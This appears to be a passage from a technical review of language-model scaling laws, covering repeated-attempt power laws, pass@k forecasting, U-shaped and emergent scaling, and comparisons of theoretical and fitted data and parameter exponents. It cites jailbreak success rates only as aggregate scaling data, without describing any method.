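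On the jailbreaking data, the exponents for six models from the Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini families ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. The curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell faster than any power law. Attacks on it succeeded for every request within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very resistant requests to slow the average decline. The same calculation explains both the power laws and the case without one, which makes this the clearest example of easy and hard items combining to produce a power law.

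It is less clear why success probabilities have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people design tests to include questions of varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report neat power laws. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of questions as well as the model, and we can't use it to infer how difficulty is distributed in ordinary text.

They also conjecture that pre-training loss may be a sum of many functions that fall at different rates, with the slowest power law dominating once computation has grown by many orders of magnitude. In the repeated-attempts result, no single part follows a power law, but this conjecture assumes a part that already does, so it doesn't explain where that power law comes from.

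### Predicting the gain from more attempts

The usual way to predict success with more attempts is to fit a straight line to the average across problems on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and use it to calculate the average for any number of attempts. They keep problems that the model never solved. If it failed all 10,000 attempts at a problem, they treat its success probability as between 0 and 1 in 10,000, which gives some information about the tail of the distribution.

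On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line fit and needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. With all the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents, although they agreed less well on jailbreaking. Hughes and co-workers had stopped attacking each request after the first success, which makes that request's success rate harder to estimate.

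*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tested forecasting methods on real data, using small samples to predict results already measured with 10,000 attempts. Straight-line fits did badly and often predicted success rates above 100 percent. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues did better but consistently underestimated success at large k. The most accurate forecasts came from adapting the number of attempts to each problem before fitting a distribution. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps, but the forecast still depends on the hardest problems, which have the fewest successes to count.

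### Scores that fall before they rise

If larger models score no better on average than smaller ones, they may have learned nothing relevant, or they may have improved on some questions and gotten worse on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found signs that such gains and losses cancel out. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks where accuracy stays flat over a wide range of training computation and then climbs. One was the MMLU exam, and the other five, including arithmetic and questions in Persian, came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks.

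Their method has four steps:

1. **Find the threshold.** They identified by eye the amount of training computation at which accuracy starts to climb. For MMLU, this was about 3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations.
2. **Score the probabilities.** Each answer gets −(1 − q)², where q is the model's probability for the correct option, rescaled so that the listed options add up to 1. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56.
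3. **Measure difficulty.** A question's difficulty is its average score over all models below the threshold.
4. **Group the questions.** They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into three or ten equal groups, and plotted each group's score against computation.

On the hardest questions, scores first fell with scale and then rose, forming a U. On the easiest, they rose, fell and then rose again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly canceled, so the average stayed flat. At about the threshold, scores on the easy questions started rising again, and the average then climbed because scores were rising in both groups.

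Wu and Lo think that hard questions contain distractions. One MMLU question asks where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and only 0.18 to the correct one. For easy questions, they point to double descent, a pattern in which networks first overfit their training data as they get larger, then recover as they get larger still. This explanation is less convincing, because language models usually see most of their training text only once.

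Part of the pattern may come from how the questions are grouped. Suppose that models below the threshold are mostly guessing. Questions whose correct option they happen to favor go into the easy group, and the rest go into the hard group. Larger models weren't used for the grouping, so even if they are also guessing, they would score lower than those models on the "easy" questions and higher on the "hard" ones. Very small models that spread their probabilities evenly would score about the same on both groups. These effects would produce an inverted U for the "easy" questions and a U for the "hard" ones without any real difference in difficulty.

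One question in the easiest MMLU group asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. On average, small models gave the four options probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, in the order listed. The correct answer, 90 percent, came first, so a preference for earlier options could by itself make this question look easy. Sorting the questions with one set of small models and plotting the scores of another set would reduce the problem.

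The curves also depend on the scoring method. When Wu and Lo scored by accuracy, the hardest groups stayed near zero after an initial drop instead of forming a clear U. When they left out the rescaling in step 2, scores on arithmetic and Persian questions no longer fell at any scale. Three tasks without a sudden climb showed no U-shapes. This is consistent with real canceling, but also with the grouping effect, because there is less chance variation to sort by when models are not guessing.

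If the canceling is real, it complicates the sub-task explanation. In the quantization model, learning a new quantum never makes a prediction worse, so a flat score means the model has learned nothing relevant. But in Wu and Lo's account, a model can learn a lot while its score is flat, and the score starts to rise when harmful changes stop outweighing useful ones.

Wu and Lo used the groups to forecast the climb from models below the threshold. They fitted one polynomial to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, averaged the two curves, and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, but an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but did not predict the acceleration.

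Wu and Lo made these forecasts after seeing the full results, which they used to find the threshold and to choose polynomials that suited the shapes of the curves. A second-degree polynomial fitted to a falling curve that is leveling off must eventually turn upward. Fourth- and sixth-degree polynomials did not forecast the hard questions well. The results show that grouping can reveal trends hidden by an average, but they are weak evidence that someone could have forecast the climb.

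*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) also groups questions before forecasting, but by how small models' scores on them change with model size. It groups them because they differ too much in difficulty for one formula to fit them all. The grouping doesn't use the large target model's results, since those are what the method is meant to forecast.

### Jumps that come from scoring

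Researchers call abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably at some scale "emergent". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes mainly from the choice of score. If an answer counts as correct only when all L tokens are right, and each is right with probability q, accuracy is about q^L, as in the earlier ten-token example.

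Small tests exaggerate the effect. With five digits and q = 0.3, accuracy is 0.24 percent, so on a 100-question test a model would most likely get every question wrong. At q = 0.6 it would get about eight right, and at q = 0.9 about 59.

They checked this on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on long answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many digits had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly in proportion to q^L.

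They then looked at published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. More than 92 percent involved one of two scores, an exact match with the target text or a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit. This percentage would be more informative if we knew how often researchers used each score on tasks without jumps. A direct comparison of scores is stronger evidence. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps in the multiple-choice grade disappeared when they switched to a score based on probabilities.

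Other researchers have found jumps that remain after such changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval, during pre-training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score all started to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Wu and Lo likewise found that their continuous score rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic, though not on Persian questions.

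*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the rule that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to screen for jumps, which divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighboring models. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent give a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence even though the last step goes from 20 to 90 percent.

Chance differences between training runs provide another test. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks on addition from different random starting points and tested whether they generalized to other lengths. The results fell into separate clusters. They stayed clustered when scored by the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole cause of the clustering. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language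 Models* (2025) makes a similar case from several continuous measures that jumped together.

Defenders of the sub-task explanation can accept most of the argument about scoring, because their claim is about the loss on individual tokens, which is already a continuous measure, and doesn't require test scores to jump. The q^L formula shows that progress can look sudden when q grows smoothly, but it isn't evidence that q does grow smoothly. On the parity puzzles, even the cross-entropy drops suddenly.

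The smooth GPT-3 curves could still hide sudden gains on carrying, or on particular multiplications, because they average over many sums and several digits. The largest model also has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so results from those two sizes can't show whether a skill appeared gradually or suddenly in between. Neither a jump in an all-or-nothing score nor a smooth average of digit errors is therefore good evidence of whether a model has learned a new sub-task.

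### Forecasting one ability

A reliable forecast of the average loss is a poor guide to a particular ability, partly because the text that determines the average has little to do with that ability. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text. This ranking had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' scores on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The models came from different families and differed in their later training, so the comparison doesn't show how well loss would rank models of different sizes within a single family.

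Patel and colleagues got better results by showing each model written solutions to the test problems, produced by three strong models. A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right next step when it sees the previous ones. They recorded measures such as how often the solution's next token was the model's first choice, with extra weight on rare tokens. A combination of 80 such measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 on tests they had not used to choose the combination. Within training runs, similar measures predicted accuracy after an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of other methods.

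Repeated attempts can also reveal an ability before it shows up in ordinary scores. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts will almost certainly fail it in a test that allows one attempt, but has an 86 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10,000. If larger models succeed once in 1,000 and once in 200 attempts, forecasters can extend the trend, whereas single attempts would have shown them only failures. This works only if they can check answers easily and lucky guesses are rare, so it is of little use for multiple-choice questions. Forecasters also can't use it to predict an ability whose success rate stays at zero until the model learns a missing sub-task.

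In that case, forecasters need to look for the missing part. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual training runs of small models would acquire an ability by watching for an internal mechanism that forms first. To measure false alarms, Howe built 33 models that lacked either the data or the architecture needed to acquire the ability. The mechanism also came before the ability in three public model families. But the ability appeared after the same number of training tokens in all the Pythia models, so they can't be used to test whether the method predicts differences between runs. The method also requires someone to already know the mechanism behind an ability, and nobody knows it for most abilities of large language models.

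## Predicted and measured exponents

Some theories of scaling predict an exponent, or a relation between two exponents, that researchers can compare with existing training runs. The comparison is difficult because measured exponents come from fitted curves, and fits to the same models can give very different values depending on the formula and the runs included.

### Same models, different exponents

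To test the quantization model, Michaud and colleagues used α_N = 0.083, which they got by fitting a straight line to the losses of six Pythia models on logarithmic axes. That fit leaves out the irreducible loss. When Barkeshli and colleagues included it, the exponent nearly doubled, to roughly 0.15, and the squared error fell almost tenfold. The smaller error is only weak evidence for their fit, because three constants will always fit six points at least as well as two. But the old fit falsely assumes that a large enough model could predict text with certainty.

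Cutting the gap to a tenth takes about a trillion times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.083, and about five million times as many with 0.15. The correction hardly affects the comparison with gradient clustering, however, because it changes the expected slope of the group sizes only from −1.08 to about −1.15, and the measured slope of −1.24, with an error of 0.2 or more, is compatible with both.

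The exponent for training steps varies even more. Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06 on Pythia's training curves, while Liu and Gore got 0.31 to 0.37 for four Pythia models. Liu and Gore fitted a separate loss floor for each model, left out the first one or two checkpoints, measured training by the sum of the learning rates instead of the number of steps, and tested the models on different text. Most of the difference probably comes from the separate floors, since a small model's loss levels off well above the irreducible loss.

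Fits that include an irreducible loss can disagree too. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so extra data lowers the loss of a small model exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + L∞.

With k = 1, this is the older additive formula. With unlimited data, only the parameter term remains, so α_N = k · a. Likewise, with unlimited parameters, α_D = k · b.

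They fitted both versions to Farseer, a published set of 404 training runs, and to SK-Grid, their own set of 134. The best-fitting k was 0.41 for Farseer and 0.31 for SK-Grid. Letting k vary cut the error by more than half when predicting the loss of models that were larger, or trained for longer, than those used in the fit.

For Farseer, it also lowered α_N from 0.27 to 0.13, α_D from 0.24 to 0.16, and the irreducible loss from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't conclude from the low irreducible loss that text is almost perfectly predictable. A loss curve can flatten because k is small or because the irreducible loss is large, and none of the runs gets close enough to the irreducible loss to tell which.

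### The data exponent and the parameter exponent

The quantization model predicts that α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), or equivalently 1/α_D = 1/α_N + 1, because a rare quantum uses no more model capacity than a common one but needs more data. The table uses this relation to calculate predictions from published fits of α_N. The researchers did not report these predictions themselves.

Two rows come from two-layer language models that Barkeshli and colleagues trained with different rules for initial weights and learning rates. The last Farseer row shows a fit by Liu and Gore, who left out the 80 runs with the highest losses.

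| Training runs and fit | α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, re-fitted | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Two-layer models, standard rule | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Two-layer models, maximal update rule | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SK-Grid, k = 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| SK-Grid, k = 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Farseer, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
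| Farseer, k = 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Farseer, k = 1, without 80 runs | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The measured α_D is above the prediction in every row. In four rows it is also above α_N, which the relation rules out. The closest match is SK-Grid with k = 0.31, the formula that also best predicted held-out SK-Grid runs.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and noted that the Chinchilla exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues were slightly closer to their own relation than to the rival rule α_D = α_N. They still judged the evidence as a whole "too messy to definitively support or contradict our model". The support from Chinchilla has since disappeared, because its low α_D of 0.28 came from a fitting program that stopped before it converged. Besiroglu and colleagues attributed this to the program averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding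 them up. Their own estimate of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, is more than five standard errors above the prediction and closer to α_N.

There are several reasons not to treat this as a refutation:

- **One exponent may not be enough.** When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each Chinchilla model size separately, α_D mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41.
- **Researchers count parameters differently.** *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes work by Pearce and Song, who attributed much of the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams to whether N includes the parameters that convert tokens to vectors. The quantization model doesn't specify which parameters hold quanta.
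- **The optimizer may change the learning times.** Chinchilla's training passed over its data about once, so the number of steps may have limited learning more than the number of examples. In the Domino model of skill learning, the exponents for steps and parameters are equal. That would give 0.35 for Chinchilla, within one standard error of the measured 0.37.

If the last point is right, the idea of quanta could still hold, but the rule that learning time is proportional to 1/frequency would not. That point can't explain why α_D is far above α_N in the two-layer models with the standard rule.

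Another possible repair fails completely. Minniti and colleagues let the room and the number of examples that a quantum needs both grow as k^δ along the list, but 1/α_D is still exactly 1/α_N + 1 for every δ. The relation could break only if room and examples grew at different rates.

Quanta are not necessarily the reason when α_D is smaller than α_N. Random walks on a random graph gave α_N = 1.03 and α_D = 0.75, even though every step in those walks was equally common.

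A theory based on correlations puts the exponents in the opposite order. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, assumes that the strengths of the correlation patterns in a model's tasks fall as k^(−ν), and derives

α_N/α_D = ν / (d · (ν + 1)),

where d stands for the overhead of the network design. If d is at least 1, α_N is always the smaller exponent. This agrees with the re-fitted Chinchilla values but not with SK-Grid. For Chinchilla it also requires ν to be about 19 when d = 1, an extremely steep decline, although the errors in the fitted exponents allow much smaller values. Neither order holds in all the data.

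The values of k agree somewhat better with the quantization model. In that model, the loss depends only on the scarcer resource. The formula of Videau and colleagues approaches this behavior as k approaches zero with α_N and α_D held fixed, because the larger of the two terms then determines the loss. The values of 0.31 and 0.41 therefore lie between a strict bottleneck and a simple sum. But for the original Chinchilla runs and a version of Farseer trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, which is close to a simple sum.

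### Predicting an exponent from text

All these tests use one measured exponent to predict another. To predict an exponent from the text alone, the quantization model would need a list of quanta and their frequencies, which nobody has. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict α_D from two statistics that they can measure. They start from the idea that a model with more training data can make use of more of the preceding text:

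1. **Distant tokens give weak hints.** "Salt" makes "pepper" more likely two tokens later but has little effect on the token fifty places later. For each distance n, compare how often every pair of tokens occurs with how often it would occur by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in these differences falls as n^(−β).
2. **Small samples hide weak hints.** In a sample of D tokens, chance produces differences proportional to 1/√D. The pattern at distance n stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than this, which takes an amount of data proportional to n^(2β). The usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
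3. **Context reduces uncertainty.** Even a perfect predictor that sees only the last n tokens has some remaining uncertainty, H_n. As n grows, H_n approaches the irreducible loss, and the difference falls as n^(−γ).
4. **The loss follows the usable context.** Substituting the usable context for n gives a loss gap proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)), so α_D = γ/(2β).

The last step assumes that once a distance becomes usable, the model soon learns to use it well. If this learning is slow, its rate sets the exponent instead.

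To measure β, the researchers counted token pairs in the training text. Most long contexts occur only once, too rarely to measure γ by counting, so they trained models on increasing amounts of data and recorded the loss separately for each context length. For short contexts, the loss settled at a stable value, which they used as an estimate of H_n. Several transformer designs, a recurrent design and a method that looks up matching passages all gave similar curves, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

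| Text | γ | β | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by GPT models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The measured values use the eight smallest amounts of data for each text. No constant in the theory was fitted to these loss curves, so this is a much stricter test than fitting a power law. For TinyStories, using twelve amounts of data instead of eight lowers the measured interval to 0.149–0.175, which only just overlaps the prediction. Some decline is expected because the usable context eventually reaches the model's maximum input length.

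A second test uses the whole set of curves of loss against D, one for each context length n. Longer contexts take more data to become useful. If the theory is right, dividing D by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should move all the curves onto one. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the curves did match for both texts, and that the match became visibly worse when they used values of β outside its error range.

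The one exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β around 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. That value of β would give α_D = 0.25, but the model's total loss still followed the slope of 0.185. The researchers have no explanation for this.

They also checked the assumption of fast learning. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, once the model had ten times the data needed to detect a distance, the loss approached its final value faster than D^(−0.185).

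### A missing constant and a short context

Both γ and the measured α_D are slopes of the loss itself, with no irreducible loss subtracted. Comparing them is still fair, because the omission affects both in the same way. If the loss after D tokens is H_n at the usable context length n, its slope against D equals the slope of H_n against n divided by 2β, whatever the irreducible loss is. But 0.185 and 0.141 are too small as exponents of the gap between the loss and the irreducible loss, so we can't compare them directly with fits that include an irreducible loss.

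*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much information two neighboring stretches of text, each C bytes long, contain about each other. The irreducible part cancels out of this quantity. If the gap in H_n falls as n^(−γ), the shared information should grow as C^(1−γ). The measured growth exponents were 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers, which implies a γ of 0.34 to 0.44. This is higher than the values for TinyStories and WikiText, as expected if omitting the irreducible loss had lowered those values. However, the texts are different, and the distances are in bytes instead of tokens.

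The shared information grew as a single power law over three orders of magnitude, so this half of the theory may hold for long contexts. The other half is less certain because correlations between tokens in WikiText follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 and a different one beyond it, and the researchers used only the first. At their largest amounts of data, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can process over 100,000 at once. If β changes with distance, α_D should change with scale.

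### Are context lengths sub-tasks?

The arithmetic is the same as for a ladder of easy and hard classes. Each doubling of the usable context takes 3.4 times as much data for TinyStories and removes 20 percent of what the theory treats as the gap, compared with 3.7 times and 17 percent for WikiText. The random grammars of Cagnetta and Wyart follow the same pattern with larger steps. Their grammar with v = 32 and m = 8 corresponds to β = 3 and γ = 2, so γ/(2β) gives the exponent of 1/3 found earlier.

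The theory is therefore consistent with two claims of the sub-task explanation, that the loss splits into parts and that a heavy tail of those parts takes very long to learn. The parts in this tail are hard because their signal is weak, not because they are rare.

It is less clear that a network learns each part suddenly. A distance becomes usable at a threshold, but the loss then approaches its final value as another power law, which can be gradual. The theory also divides the task by context length rather than by skill, so it treats matching a verb to its subject, remembering a character's name and closing a quotation as one part if each uses a word from 20 tokens back. These could be separate quanta that tend to become learnable at about the same time, or the network could improve smoothly on all of them. The exponent would be the same either way, so the successful prediction supports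 the idea that the parts range from easy to hard, but it doesn't show that they are discrete skills.

### One third for every model

Liu and Gore's fixed exponents, 1/3 for training time and 1 for both width and depth, don't depend on the statistics of the text. For well-proportioned models, they give α_N = α_D = 1/3. Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three families of models with the exponents fixed, then checked what happened when the exponents were free:

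- **Pythia.** The exponents for training time were between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence on width and depth is weak, because it consists of three constants fitted to six models.
- **Chinchilla.** The exponents were 0.34 ± 0.01 for data, 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth.
- **Farseer.** Width and depth grow in proportion in these models, so the fit can't separate them. The exponents were 0.30 ± 0.01 for parameters and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data.

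The results for time and data are close to 1/3, and both exponents in Besiroglu and colleagues' separate fit to Chinchilla are within two standard errors of 1/3. But the Farseer exponent of 0.30 is more than three standard errors below 1/3, and the width exponent of 0.87 is about two standard errors below 1.

The choice of runs also favored the hypothesis. Liu and Gore left out 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of 404 Farseer runs because these models had trained too little for the formula to apply. They chose how many to leave out by minimizing the uncertainty of the constants in the formula with fixed exponents, which rewards leaving out runs that don't fit it. When Videau and colleagues fitted an additive formula to a different selection of Farseer runs, they got exponents of 0.27 and 0.24 instead of 0.30 and 0.35. The two fits also give quite different total losses for the same model size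 and amount of data, so the teams may have measured loss differently.

### Two stages of training

Both theories could be right if, as Liu and Gore suggest, the statistics of text set the exponent early in training and softmax sets it later. This fits the earlier theory of softmax, in which Liu and colleagues expected the exponent of 1/3 only in an intermediate stage. In their toy experiments, runs with too low a learning rate didn't get far enough into that stage to show the exponent clearly.

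For the proposed stages to work, the data-limited exponent would also have to rise at larger scales. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how low the loss can go with D tokens when model size and computation are not limits. A model that reads the same tokens only once shouldn't do better. But if the data-limited gap kept falling as D^(−0.14) and the single-pass gap kept falling as D^(−1/3), the single-pass gap would soon become the smaller of the two.

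Leaving out the irreducible loss may explain the disagreement without any stages. The slope of the gap between the loss and the irreducible loss equals the slope of the loss divided by the gap's share of the loss. WikiText's slope of 0.141 would become 1/3 if about 58 percent of the loss in the measured range were irreducible, and TinyStories' slope of 0.185 would become 1/3 at about 44 percent. Such shares are plausible, since in the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, 84 percent of the loss of a model with a billion parameters and unlimited data is irreducible.

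Researchers could test this by including an irreducible loss when they fit the existing curves for both texts. If the exponents then agree at about 1/3, that would support fixed exponents. If they still differ by the amount that γ and β predict, the exponents must depend on the text's statistics.

The last table compares the main predictions with the measurements.

| Theory | Prediction | Measurement | Fit |
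|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | α_D = 0.26 for Chinchilla | 0.37 | poor |
| Quantization model | α_D = 0.18 for SK-Grid, k = 0.31 | 0.20 | close |
| Domino model | α_S = α_N = 0.35 for Chinchilla | 0.37 | close |
| Majumdar's correlation theory | α_N smaller than α_D | true for Chinchilla, false for SK-Grid | mixed |
| Usable context | slope of 0.185 for TinyStories | 0.173 to 0.185 | close, weaker with more data |
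| Usable context | slope of 0.141 for WikiText | 0.147 to 0.161 | close, over a short range |
| Fixed exponents | 1/3 in training time for Pythia | 0.31 to 0.37 | close |
| Fixed exponents | 1 in width and in depth for Chinchilla | 0.87 and 0.97 | fair |
| Fixed exponents | α_N = α_D = 1/3 for Farseer | 0.30 and 0.35, or 0.27 and 0.24 | depends on the runs and the measure of loss |
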